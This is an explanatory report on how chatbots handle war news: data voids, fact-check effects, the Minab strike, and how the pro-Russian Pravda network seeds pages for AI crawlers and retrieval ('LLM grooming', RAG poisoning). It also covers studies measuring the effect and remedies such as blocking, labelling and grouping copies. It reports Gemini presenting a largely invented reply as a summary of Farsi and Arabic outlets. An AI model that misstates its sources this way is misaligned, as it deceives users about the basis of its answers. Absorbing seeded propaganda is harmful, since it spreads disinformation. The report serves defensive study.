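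NPR reports that Wack's working paper found AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The company NewsGuard, which rates news sites and worked with NPR on the July test, has seen the same weakness. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists breaking news and data voids among the difficulties its audits consistently find.

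A chatbot may also fill gaps with invented details when a search returns few results. On 1 March 2026, a blogger asked Gemini to search Persian and Arabic news for details of a strike on the Iranian city of Minab the day before. According to woborders.blog's *Worse than useless* (2026), Gemini presented its reply as a summary of "Farsi and Arabic news outlets". The opening was based on a three-paragraph English-language article from India, and the blogger concluded that Gemini had probably made up much of the rest. This is one person's experience, but the request is typical of the first days of a war.

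An answer given soon after an event should be short. It can report what each side has said and when, and add that no independent check has appeared. The time matters because a chatbot normally can't correct an answer that somebody has already read and passed on.

### How answers change after a fact-check

Since February 2026, Full Fact has tested whether its articles improve chatbots' answers. Just before an article is published, the reporter writes a neutral question about the claim being checked and puts it to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models. Full Fact asks again after publication.

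In the first five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. Some entries cover several chatbots. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so the figures don't give an error rate.

Many answers improved. Every chatbot that had accepted an AI-made picture of a broken aeroplane window corrected itself once the article appeared. Grok stopped treating a fake picture of burning ambulances as real and cited Full Fact. But five of the six later errors were repeats of earlier ones. For example, Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. In the sixth, which was new, Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was mayor, as one would expect from a model trained before the election.

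Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for software developers. Google said it had retested the claims on the Gemini website and they "were consistently debunked". But it ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the results can't show what Gemini would have answered before the fact-checks existed. OpenAI also said that the developer channel differs from the ChatGPT most people use, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Both companies have a point about ordinary use, but the comparison of answers before and after the fact-checks were published doesn't depend on whether the tests matched ordinary use.

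Corrections within days must come from retrieval, since companies don't retrain their models that fast. Fact-checks also have a slower effect through training. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. The preprint *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* examined 2,268 answers from four leading models about 63 fabrications from state-sponsored influence operations. The models rejected 93% of the fabrications that a certified fact-checker had debunked and 76% of the others. Overall, 3% of answers repeated the fabrication outright, and 16% left it unclear whether the claim was true.

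When published corrections were available during training, the models' answers repeated words from them, which suggests that the fact-checks themselves made a difference. They may not explain the whole gap of 17 percentage points, because fact-checkers tend to choose widely spread claims, which other journalists also write about. Fact-checks used in training help users only once a later model is released, perhaps after the fighting has ended.

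Fact-checkers can do more about retrieval. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted how often Grok mentioned Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. The number rose from three on 27 February 2026 to 147 the next day, when the war began, and reached 560 by the ceasefire. The count doesn't measure accuracy, and some of Grok's answers were still wrong. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it* describes Grok identifying old footage of an Israeli strike in Gaza as recent footage from Tehran.

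ASL19 also cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. When a fact-checker blocks crawlers, a chatbot's answer may include a false claim without its correction.

### One strike at two hours, two days and a month

At about 11:22 on the morning of 28 February 2026, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab. Iranian outlets began to report the strike at 1:47 pm, with an initial toll of five dead. A chatbot searching at 1:22 pm would have found no news reports. It should have said that none had appeared yet and that this didn't mean nothing had happened. Half an hour later, it could have written: "Iranian media report that a strike has hit a girls' school in Minab and killed at least five people. I have found no independent confirmation, and it isn't clear who carried out the strike. The toll may change."

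In the next two days, some posts claimed that the videos came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Others blamed a stray Iranian missile, often citing unrelated material as evidence. ASL19 reports that Factnameh had started checking the videos within hours and traced key footage to the school. A good answer on 2 March would state that a strike had hit the school and that fact-checkers had matched videos to the site. It would also give the Iranian authorities' latest toll, with its date, and add that no independent investigator had established who was responsible. On 3 March, the UN human rights office called for an investigation without naming anyone, according to The Times of Israel's *US probe said to indicate American forces likely launched strike*.

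Better evidence soon came from the American side. On 5 March, Reuters' *US investigation points to likely US responsibility in Iran school strike* cited two US officials who said military investigators thought US forces had probably carried out the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that this was the investigation's preliminary finding and that outdated targeting data might explain the mistake. The officials were anonymous, but their account contradicted Trump's suggestion that Iran could be to blame, and investigators rarely have a motive to blame their own side falsely. Based on these reports, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for reform and accountability. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported for Reuters on 13 March that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declined to comment on the finding.

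A month after the strike, a chatbot could have answered: "US forces probably fired the missile. Officials told reporters in early March that a US military investigation had reached this preliminary conclusion, but the Pentagon has not published its findings. Iran said in March that 168 children had died." It could have added, citing an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026), that the formal investigation would probably take months and that other reports gave at least 165 civilian deaths. Later reporting lowered the death toll to 156, including 120 pupils, so an old toll can also be too high.

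The sentence about the Pentagon also needs a date. Members of Congress were still demanding the findings in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). On 15 October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections. A chatbot asked about this now should search again before repeating that the findings are unpublished.

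## Searching the web when some pages are planted or one-sided

When a chatbot searches for news of a war, some of the pages it finds may have been published mainly to influence AI systems that learn from them or retrieve them. This practice is called seeding, though some writers call it "LLM grooming". Other pages are openly one-sided, such as a state news agency's report of what its own army says. Researchers have tested how often such material ends up in chatbots' answers, and their figures range from 5% to about 70%, mostly because they asked different questions and scored the replies differently.

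### The Pravda network

Most of the research concerns the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed it in 2024 and attributed it to Tigerweb, an IT company based in Crimea. The European Union imposed sanctions on the company and its founder in 2025, according to DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026). DFRLab is a group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that researches online influence operations.

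The network automatically copies and translates nearly all its content from Telegram channels and Russian media. In March 2026 its five biggest sources were TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. DFRLab puts its size at more than 150 websites in more than 80 languages. *Link by link* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, counts 87 sites, with 5.8 million articles since 2014. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated the output at about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or about one every nine seconds.

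Many of these articles are for readers far from the front. An earlier count in DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* has 394,400 articles aimed at France and 376,700 at Germany, compared with 270,300 at Ukraine, although the Ukrainian figure leaves out sites for individual cities.

Few people seem to read the network's sites. The web-analytics company SimilarWeb estimated that one of the English-language sites had 955 visitors a month, while RT's site had about 14.4 million. The American Sunlight Project found that the sites had no search function, poor formatting and unreliable scrolling. But programs can read them easily. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) shows that the main English site gives web crawlers a full directory of its pages.

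The American Sunlight Project inferred from all this that the network's real audience was AI systems. A talk by John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, gives the idea some support. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) quote him telling a conference of Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The talk shows that at least one propagandist had this aim, but not that Tigerweb built its sites for it. Researchers have documented the network's motives much less thoroughly than its output. The sites also carry banned outlets' articles to European readers, and a huge article count may impress whoever pays for the work.

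### How a planted page reaches an answer

One way is through training. Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many training collections, held 37 articles from the network's main English site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly release of the archive has about 2 billion items, and developers filter it before training, so the articles may never have reached a model. DFRLab tested this by giving Llama 3.1 the first sentence of an article to see if it could write the rest. Because Llama's training cutoff of December 2023 was too early for most Pravda articles, DFRLab tried another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, one of whose sites had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The model could not reproduce any of the text DFRLab tried.

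DFRLab also examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Their web pages load the text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive saved empty pages. That makes the sites a poor way to get these articles to AI developers. But the same sites carry paid press releases that load normally, and Llama completed one from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN almost word for word.

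Ridl, an online magazine about Russia, reported that nobody had uncovered a comparable large effort by Iran or North Korea. Researchers have looked hardest at Russia, so this is weak evidence that other governments have made no such effort.

Planted pages can reach a chatbot much faster through retrieval, because it can find a page on the day it appears. The page may also reach the chatbot through another website. ISD found 919 sites that had linked to a Pravda article within a year. It reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81% of those pages treated the article as credible. Only 3% explained that it came from a Russia-aligned operation. The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes were among the sites that cited Pravda articles as ordinary sources. Search engines treat links as a sign of trust, so even a link in a rebuttal can help a planted page rank higher.

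### Seeding or data voids?

In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. They concluded that the network had "infected" Western AI tools.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions about Kremlin claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of the 34 used the site to support the claim.

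Pravda links turned up where reliable coverage was scarce. Of the 13 questions, three were about claims that major news outlets had already debunked, and these produced no Pravda links in 96 answers. Five questions from NewsGuard's own audit produced 14 links in 160 answers, and five modelled on very specific Pravda stories produced 20 in 160. The researchers reasoned that if seeding had worked, the links would have turned up for all kinds of questions, so they blamed data voids rather than deliberate manipulation.

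They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for choosing obscure claims, and for counting some answers as failures even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation. Their own test was small, as they acknowledge, and its average of 8% understates a serious problem in one product. Nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot, which gave 104 of the answers, so it must have cited the network in close to a third of them.

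Seeding and data voids are also more compatible than the argument makes them seem. Alyukov and colleagues thought it unlikely that the network targets data voids on purpose, because it copies everything, including stories that Western media cover widely. But a network that publishes every nine seconds will fill many gaps without aiming at them. Mass publishing puts a Pravda article in the gap, and a chatbot picks it because better pages are lacking. Their results do count against the stronger claim that volume alone changes answers on well-covered subjects.

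For the ISD study *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of 300 answers, 18% cited a source attributed to the Russian state, such as RT, a ministry or a site tied to an intelligence agency. Only two links in the test came from the Pravda network.

Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, found the same on a much larger scale. Working for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, they analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election. Pravda sites accounted for 1% of citations to hostile states' sources, and most of the rest were to ordinary Russian state media and institutions. The chatbots cited hostile states' sources most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain these citations. They did so far more often when answering in Russian, and they rarely pointed out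 that the source belonged to a state. The answers were generally factual.

### Why the figures differ

Three more tests appeared in the second half of 2026. The British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or amplified the claims and 52% directly rebutted them. Another 31% used the claims without giving their source.

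The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely cover. About seven in ten answers from each model repeated a contested or false claim.

The largest test is reported in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* by two Princeton researchers, Greene and Shapiro (2026). They used software to write 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine, and to collect nearly 90,000 answers from five models. Fewer than 10% of answers agreed with Kremlin narratives even when the question was about one, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

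| Test | Questions about | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Kremlin claims, mostly obscure | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same claims | Citing a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | Five topics related to the war in Ukraine | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
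| Demos, in InternetUA | Claims from one sanctioned outlet | Supporting or amplifying the claim | About 17% |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Kremlin narratives about Ukraine | Agreeing with the narrative | Under 10% |

How often chatbots cite Russian state-attributed sources depends heavily on the questions they are asked. In the ISD test, these sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions such as "Are there war crimes being committed in Ukraine?", 18% of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for one. Somebody who asks for a list of Ukrainian war crimes will get more Russian sources because Russian outlets publish such lists.

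Failure rates also depend on how failure is defined. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the chatbot went on to question it. By that measure, Mistral repeated the claim in 71% of its answers and Claude in 70%. Mistral stated the claim as fact in 48% of those answers, or about 34% of all its answers, and Claude did so in 28%, or about 20% of all its answers. Counting only claims stated as fact therefore cuts Mistral's rate by about half and Claude's by more than two-thirds. NewsGuard's later *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) gives a failure rate of 24% on Pravda claims, but this includes cases in which the chatbot did not respond.

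Citing a source also doesn't mean endorsing it. A chatbot asked for Russia's position on peace talks should cite the Russian government, and the ISD test would count that citation in its 18%. Citations can still mislead when a chatbot doesn't explain them. Of the 30 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found a Pravda link that didn't support the false claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third treated it as one source among "conflicting reports".

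For common questions about a war, then, current chatbots seldom repeat planted claims as fact. The danger is much greater for questions about small, recent events, such as which side captured a village this week, and these are a large part of what people want to know.

Russia's defence ministry announced on 19 July 2026 that its troops had taken the village of Volnoye, in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether this was true, and the replies ranged from "no evidence" to a plain yes. Claude attributed the claim to the ministry and said that every report it had found came from Russian state media, with no independent confirmation. GDI considers the claim false, but a lack of coverage doesn't prove that, since reporters can't visit every village. Claude's answer was better because it matched what the available sources supported.

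### Compared with a search engine

People who don't ask a chatbot will often use a search engine, which also finds planted pages. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard compared six chatbots with four search engines. They took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral and the other was leading, meaning that it took an unproven or false claim for granted. They put all 30 questions to the chatbots and search engines.

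The chatbots correctly debunked the false narrative about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of a leading question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only the worst failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the falsehood at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots failed less often.

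This result is encouraging, particularly because a search engine needed only one good link to pass, even at the bottom of the page. But search results also show each outlet's name, which a chatbot can leave out of its answer.

The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots and failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's debunked most of the false narratives, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing no longer produces summaries for the failed questions that NPR shared with Microsoft. Google objected that questions like these are "rare", which is probably true, but data voids occur on rare questions.

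Questionable sources may have contributed to some of the chatbots' mistakes. State-aligned sites appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a narrative than in answers where it succeeded. But a subject with little good coverage would produce both more state-aligned links and more wrong answers, so the sites may not have caused the failures.

### One government's media, or everyone's

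Li and colleagues, who counted state media in training text, also tested how models answer after retrieving articles from a collection the researchers had chosen. They used 720 questions about which claimant each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. The same question came in several languages, so a model had to answer about Crimea in Russian, Ukrainian and English.

In one version, the model could retrieve only state media from the country whose language the question was in, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. In the other, it could retrieve state media from all the claimants. For comparison, the researchers also tested the models with Wikipedia and with no retrieval.

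When the models read one country's media, they shifted towards that country's claims, and their answers differed more between languages. The effect was strongest with the country's English-language articles, which governments write for foreigners. To measure bias, the researchers compared answers in the controlling country's language with answers in the other claimants' languages on how well they agreed with Wikipedia. For two of the four models, the relative difference was more than 100%.

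Pooling the claimants' media made every model more consistent across languages and less biased, but it made the answers less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy by checking whether a model's English answer agreed with Wikipedia. Retrieving from Wikipedia itself improved accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. Retrieving from state media lowered it in eight of 16 and raised it in two. The largest drops came from the pooled collections.

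The test used Wikipedia as its answer key, which gave Wikipedia an advantage as a source, and who owns a disputed territory is partly a legal and political question. The models tested were also old (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B), and the researchers have not yet repeated the experiment with newer ones, which may handle conflicting sources better. But the result makes sense. A chatbot that reads the Russian and Ukrainian ministries' accounts of the same night can detect that they disagree, but it can't determine from them which one is right. It needs sources outside both governments, and the pooled collections had none for most disputes.

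### Blocking and labelling

The simplest remedy is to stop a chatbot from retrieving certain websites. Developers can do this immediately, whereas removing something a model has already learned may require retraining it. In the EU, sanctions also give companies a legal reason to consider blocking sites. Reporters Without Borders found in 2026 that most chatbots give users access to content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026).

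GDI tested Claude with and without a list of 191 blocked sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, with 10 without the list and 13 with it. The sample is too small to rule out a real effect, though the result suggests that the claims also reach chatbots through sites that aren't on the list.

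There are many ways for that to happen. RT registered a second web address, swentr.site, in March 2022, and DFRLab found that it still worked throughout the EU in 2026. In the ISD test, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, and did so in Italian, Spanish and German. Then there are the hundreds of sites that link to Pravda articles. Demos gives the name "RAG poisoning" to placing false material on sites that look trustworthy, so that chatbots will retrieve it. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, a technical name for answering from retrieved documents.)

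Blocking a warring side's official outlets also has a drawback, because users may need to know what that side claims. Blocking the Pravda network doesn't have this drawback, because the network copies nearly everything from outlets that a chatbot can cite directly. It makes sense for developers to block covert networks that mainly copy, and to keep openly state-run outlets available but labeled, except where the law requires otherwise. The same test should apply to every side's covert sites, although existing lists of them are probably most complete for Russia.

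Maristany de las Casas recommends that companies block Russian state-attributed sources or label them with their origin and ownership, and that they build a shared list of these sources. The 1,183 web addresses that Li and colleagues collected for their count of state media would be a good start. A search system could attach to each page its outlet's grade for government control before the model reads it.

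The label should appear in the answer itself, because most users don't regularly open the links. "TASS, a Russian state news agency, reports that the defence ministry says..." is clear even to readers who have never heard of TASS. In the NPR test, when asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT similarly answered that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Labelling works less well for covert sites, since somebody has to expose them first, and for private outlets that repeat an official claim without attributing it.

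### Counting copies as one source

On 3 February 2026, twenty Pravda websites and nine Telegram channels reported in eleven languages that President Zelensky had phoned the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, and described the situation at the front as "catastrophic". All of them cited one short article from Radio Prima, a Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab concluded that it probably never took place.

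A chatbot that counted pages would overestimate the support for this story. Suppose a report is twice as likely to appear if the event happened as if it didn't. One report then doubles the odds that the event happened. Twenty independent reports would multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, but twenty copies of one report only double them. Chatbots don't do this calculation when they write an answer, but they can make the same mistake if they treat each page as separate evidence.

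A search system can find some copies by matching strings of words, but this fails when the copies are in different languages. Comparing the claims themselves works better for a network that translates everything. Li and colleagues first translated Russian- and Ukrainian-language statements into English, which let them sort the statements into shared topics. The system can also trace each page to the source it credits. Sputnik and TASS both cited the defence ministry in their reports on Volnoye, so the two agencies and the ministry count as one source.

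Grouping reports by similarity can discard real confirmation. Two reporters who independently visit the same village will describe similar things, and a crude system might merge their reports. The chatbot should therefore group reports by where the information came from, and use similar wording only as a reason to check for a shared source.

### Looking for confirmation and admitting there is none

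After it has grouped the copies, a chatbot can search again for evidence from outside the warring sides. It should search for the event rather than the claim's wording, which will mostly bring back the same pages. For a captured village, that could mean dated maps of the front, satellite pictures or videos matched to the place. A Ukrainian denial would be worth reporting, but it wouldn't be independent. DeepState, one of the groups Claude named in its answer about Volnoye, maps the front in detail but is also Ukrainian.

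A second look may help even without a new search. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. His claim is based on experience rather than measurement, but developers could easily test it by adding this step to answers about wars. It would make those answers slower and more expensive.

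Often the second search will find nothing, and the chatbot should then tell the user. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines show warning banners when a search falls into a data void and pass the warning on to chatbots. Search engines already use such banners, but inconsistently. The researchers also suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill gaps in advance. That could help with old claims that keep coming back, such as the story of secret American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, but not with claims about new attacks, which news organisations can't cover in advance.

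A search can return many reports but little evidence, as with the false reports of an attack on Karachi, so a chatbot can't rely on the number of results to recognise thin coverage. A chatbot that looked for first-hand evidence that night could have answered: "Several Indian channels report an attack, but I can't find verified footage or a statement from the navy, and the port authority denies it."

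## Telling settled claims from disputed ones

After a chatbot has gathered reports about a war and grouped copies of the same report, it has to decide what to state as fact. Some claims are settled because evidence independent of the warring sides has established them well enough. Others are disputed because the sides contest them and independent evidence hasn't yet resolved the disagreement. Many more are unknown because there is little evidence either way.

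A chatbot can state a disputed claim as fact, or it can create false balance by presenting a settled claim and its denial as equally supported. No fixed habit avoids both mistakes, because a chatbot that always picks a side will sometimes repeat propaganda, and one that never does will treat a proven massacre as a matter of opinion.

### Four steps for sorting a claim

A developer could write the following procedure into a model's instructions:

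1. Split the claim into parts that evidence could decide separately. "Moscow ordered its troops to massacre civilians in Bucha" has at least three: civilians died violently, Russian troops killed them, and somebody in Moscow ordered it.
2. For each part, set aside evidence that rests only on a belligerent's word. Keep anything a party admits against its own interest, and any material from a party that outsiders can check, such as a video they can match to a street.
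3. Ask what the remaining evidence establishes: that the event happened, who was responsible, or what the law calls it.
4. Call the part settled if this evidence establishes it and nothing of similar quality contradicts it. Call it disputed if the parties contest it and the evidence doesn't decide, and unknown if there is almost nothing to weigh. Note the date, because new findings can change the result.

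Independence is a matter of degree. A Ukrainian prosecutor and a Russian one both work for belligerents. UN monitors need a government's permission to enter a country, but that government doesn't write their findings. Even a fully independent source can settle only some kinds of question:

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Final judgment of an international court | The facts and legal responsibility in that case | Anything outside the case |
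| Interim court order | That the judges saw a serious enough risk to order protection | Whether the state broke the law |
| Arrest warrant from an international court | That the judges found reasonable grounds to suspect a person | Whether the person is guilty |
| UN commission of inquiry | Detailed findings from witnesses, records and images | A binding legal ruling |
| Open-source investigation, which uses public videos and satellite images | Where and when something happened, and sometimes which unit was there | Orders, motives and anything that no camera recorded |

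Chatbots also need to read court judgments carefully. In 2007 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears cases between states, held that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It also held that Serbia had not committed this genocide but had failed to prevent it. A chatbot would be wrong to say that the court convicted Serbia of genocide or that it cleared Serbia entirely.

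### The killings in Bucha

Russian troops occupied Bucha, a town near Kyiv, for most of March 2022 and left around the 30th. A few days later, journalists filmed bodies lying along Yablunska Street. Russia's defence ministry said that no resident had suffered violence while its troops were there and that Ukraine had staged the scene after they left.

Satellite images contradict that account. The New York Times compared them with the footage and found bodies lying in the same places by 11 March, nearly three weeks before the troops withdrew. The images came from a company in the United States, which was arming Ukraine, but they match what witnesses told investigators. In December 2022 the UN human rights office reported that it had documented the killing of 73 civilians in Bucha and was still checking another 105 cases. A UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had committed wilful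 killings, a war crime, in areas they controlled. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for a pattern of unlawful killings of civilians in Ukraine.

It is therefore settled that Russian forces killed civilians in Bucha, and the claim that the killings were staged is false. The total number of victims is less certain, and satellite images can't show whether senior commanders ordered the killings. A chatbot can state the settled facts flatly and still be cautious about the death toll and the commanders' role.

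The sentence "Ukraine says Russian troops killed civilians in Bucha, while Russia says the scene was staged" is a typical example of false balance. It correctly reports what each government said, but it makes a settled question look open.

### The genocide allegation against Israel

The 1948 Genocide Convention lists five acts, such as killing members of a group or imposing living conditions meant to destroy it. They amount to genocide only if the perpetrator intends to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, in whole or in part. The allegation against Israel therefore concerns both what its forces did in Gaza and why, and much of the argument is about intent. Israel says it is fighting Hamas, which led the attack of 7 October 2023, and not the Palestinians as a group.

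South Africa brought a case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in December 2023. The next month, the court ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts and to let more aid into Gaza. Many news reports said the judges had found a "plausible" case of genocide. Joan Donoghue, who had presided over the court, later told the BBC this was a misreading. The judges had decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, which is a much weaker finding.

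The court has not yet ruled on whether Israel committed genocide, and it extended the deadline for Israel's written defence into 2026. A separate court, the International Criminal Court, issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024, for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity, not genocide. A chatbot would be wrong to say that either court has found genocide, or to treat the lack of a judgment as an acquittal.

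In September 2025 a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council went further than the courts have and concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, and it inferred the intent from officials' statements and the way Israel fought the war. Israel called the report false and considers the commission biased. In 2024 the same commission had concluded that Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups committed war crimes on 7 October. The commission is made up of independent experts and doesn't speak for the whole UN, so "the UN has ruled that it is genocide" overstates the finding. Writing only that "critics accuse Israel of genocide" leaves out that a UN-appointed inquiry reached this conclusion.

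Under the four steps, the legal conclusion counts as disputed. But a good answer would also make clear that the finding comes from an outside inquiry and the denial from a party to the war.

A chatbot can describe deaths, destruction and limits on aid once independent evidence establishes them, even if no court has ruled on whether they amount to genocide. Only the legal conclusion has to wait. Critics can object that waiting for judges means calling every genocide "disputed" until it is over, and the ICJ's judgment on Srebrenica did come more than eleven years after the killings. But the legal conclusion could be settled before a court rules if several independent investigations agreed and none of similar quality disagreed.

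### How many jets did India lose?

On 7 May 2025 Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian fighter jets, three of them French-built Rafales. It later raised the total to six. India did not confirm any losses at first. At the end of May its chief of defence staff, Anil Chauhan, told Bloomberg that India had lost aircraft, but would not say how many and called the figure of six "absolutely incorrect".

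India's admission that it lost jets settles part of Pakistan's claim, because India had a strong reason to deny any losses. US officials had also told Reuters that Pakistani aircraft had brought down at least two Indian jets. The total of six, and whether three of them were Rafales, remain disputed. India's later claim to have shot down five Pakistani fighters and one larger aircraft is also disputed, since Pakistan denied losing any.

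When India blocked The Wire over its article about a downed jet, a chatbot should have called the whole claim disputed. Three weeks later, it should have stated as fact that India had lost aircraft. A model that had learned to treat Pakistani claims as false would have kept giving the old answer.

### Loaded words

Words like "invasion", "annexed" and "terrorist" contain claims, so a chatbot can also sort them as settled or disputed. It should ask what would have to be true for the word to apply and whether independent evidence establishes that.

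An invasion is the entry of one country's armed forces into another against its will. Russia announced in February 2022 that it was sending troops into Ukraine, and Ukraine fought them, so the word "invasion" is settled. Russia's claim that the invasion was legal is a separate question. A week after the announcement, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore Russia's aggression, and five voted against. A chatbot should use "special military operation" only when attributing it to the Russian government.

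"Annexed" also passes the test for Crimea. Russian soldiers took control of the peninsula in 2014, as President Vladimir Putin later acknowledged, and Russia then made it part of its territory by law. Most countries reject the claim behind "rejoined", the word Russian state media use, so a chatbot can't use it as a neutral description.

"Terrorist" is harder because countries have never agreed on a full legal definition and keep their own lists instead. The United States and the European Union list Hamas, and Russia's Supreme Court declared Ukraine's Azov regiment a terrorist organisation in 2022. A chatbot can report both designations accurately if it names who made them, which the phrase "a designated terrorist organisation" doesn't do on its own. It usually helps the reader more to describe what happened, for example that gunmen killed 26 civilians in Kashmir. Some people will feel that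 avoiding the word softens the crime. Saying plainly that the gunmen attacked civilians answers much of that concern, and the chatbot can add that India and others call the attack terrorism.

The same test applies to the adjective "genocidal", which Turkey's state agency used without attribution. As long as the legal conclusion is disputed, a chatbot should attribute the word to whoever uses it.

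### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, honesty and transparency is one of the five values underlying the version of 29 October 2026. The model should approach questions objectively by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one by guessing what they would like to hear. So a user who writes "special military operation" hasn't asked for the Russian government's view.

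The Spec is a goal, and OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has detailed rules on contested subjects. Under these rules, the model should describe significant views fairly and give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. It should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing somebody. If there is no valid opposing perspective, it should answer plainly, without "false neutrality". The facts in an answer shouldn't change with the wording of the question. Refusing to discuss a polarising event also counts as pursuing an agenda. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with a later one and found them similar overall in philosophy and practice.

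These are sensible rules for a war, except that "acceptance" and "evidence" can conflict. Many people in Russia may believe that Ukraine staged the killings in Bucha, but their belief is not evidence of who killed the victims. Acceptance is a reasonable guide to how much space a political opinion deserves, but a chatbot should judge factual claims only on the evidence.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets out similar aims. Claude should be accurate on every topic, use neutral terms over loaded ones where possible, and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be able to describe each side's views in words that side would recognise. Anthropic includes these aims in the instructions Claude receives before each conversation on Claude.ai, and has trained models towards matching character traits since early 2024.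 Businesses that build their own products on Claude don't have to follow these aims.

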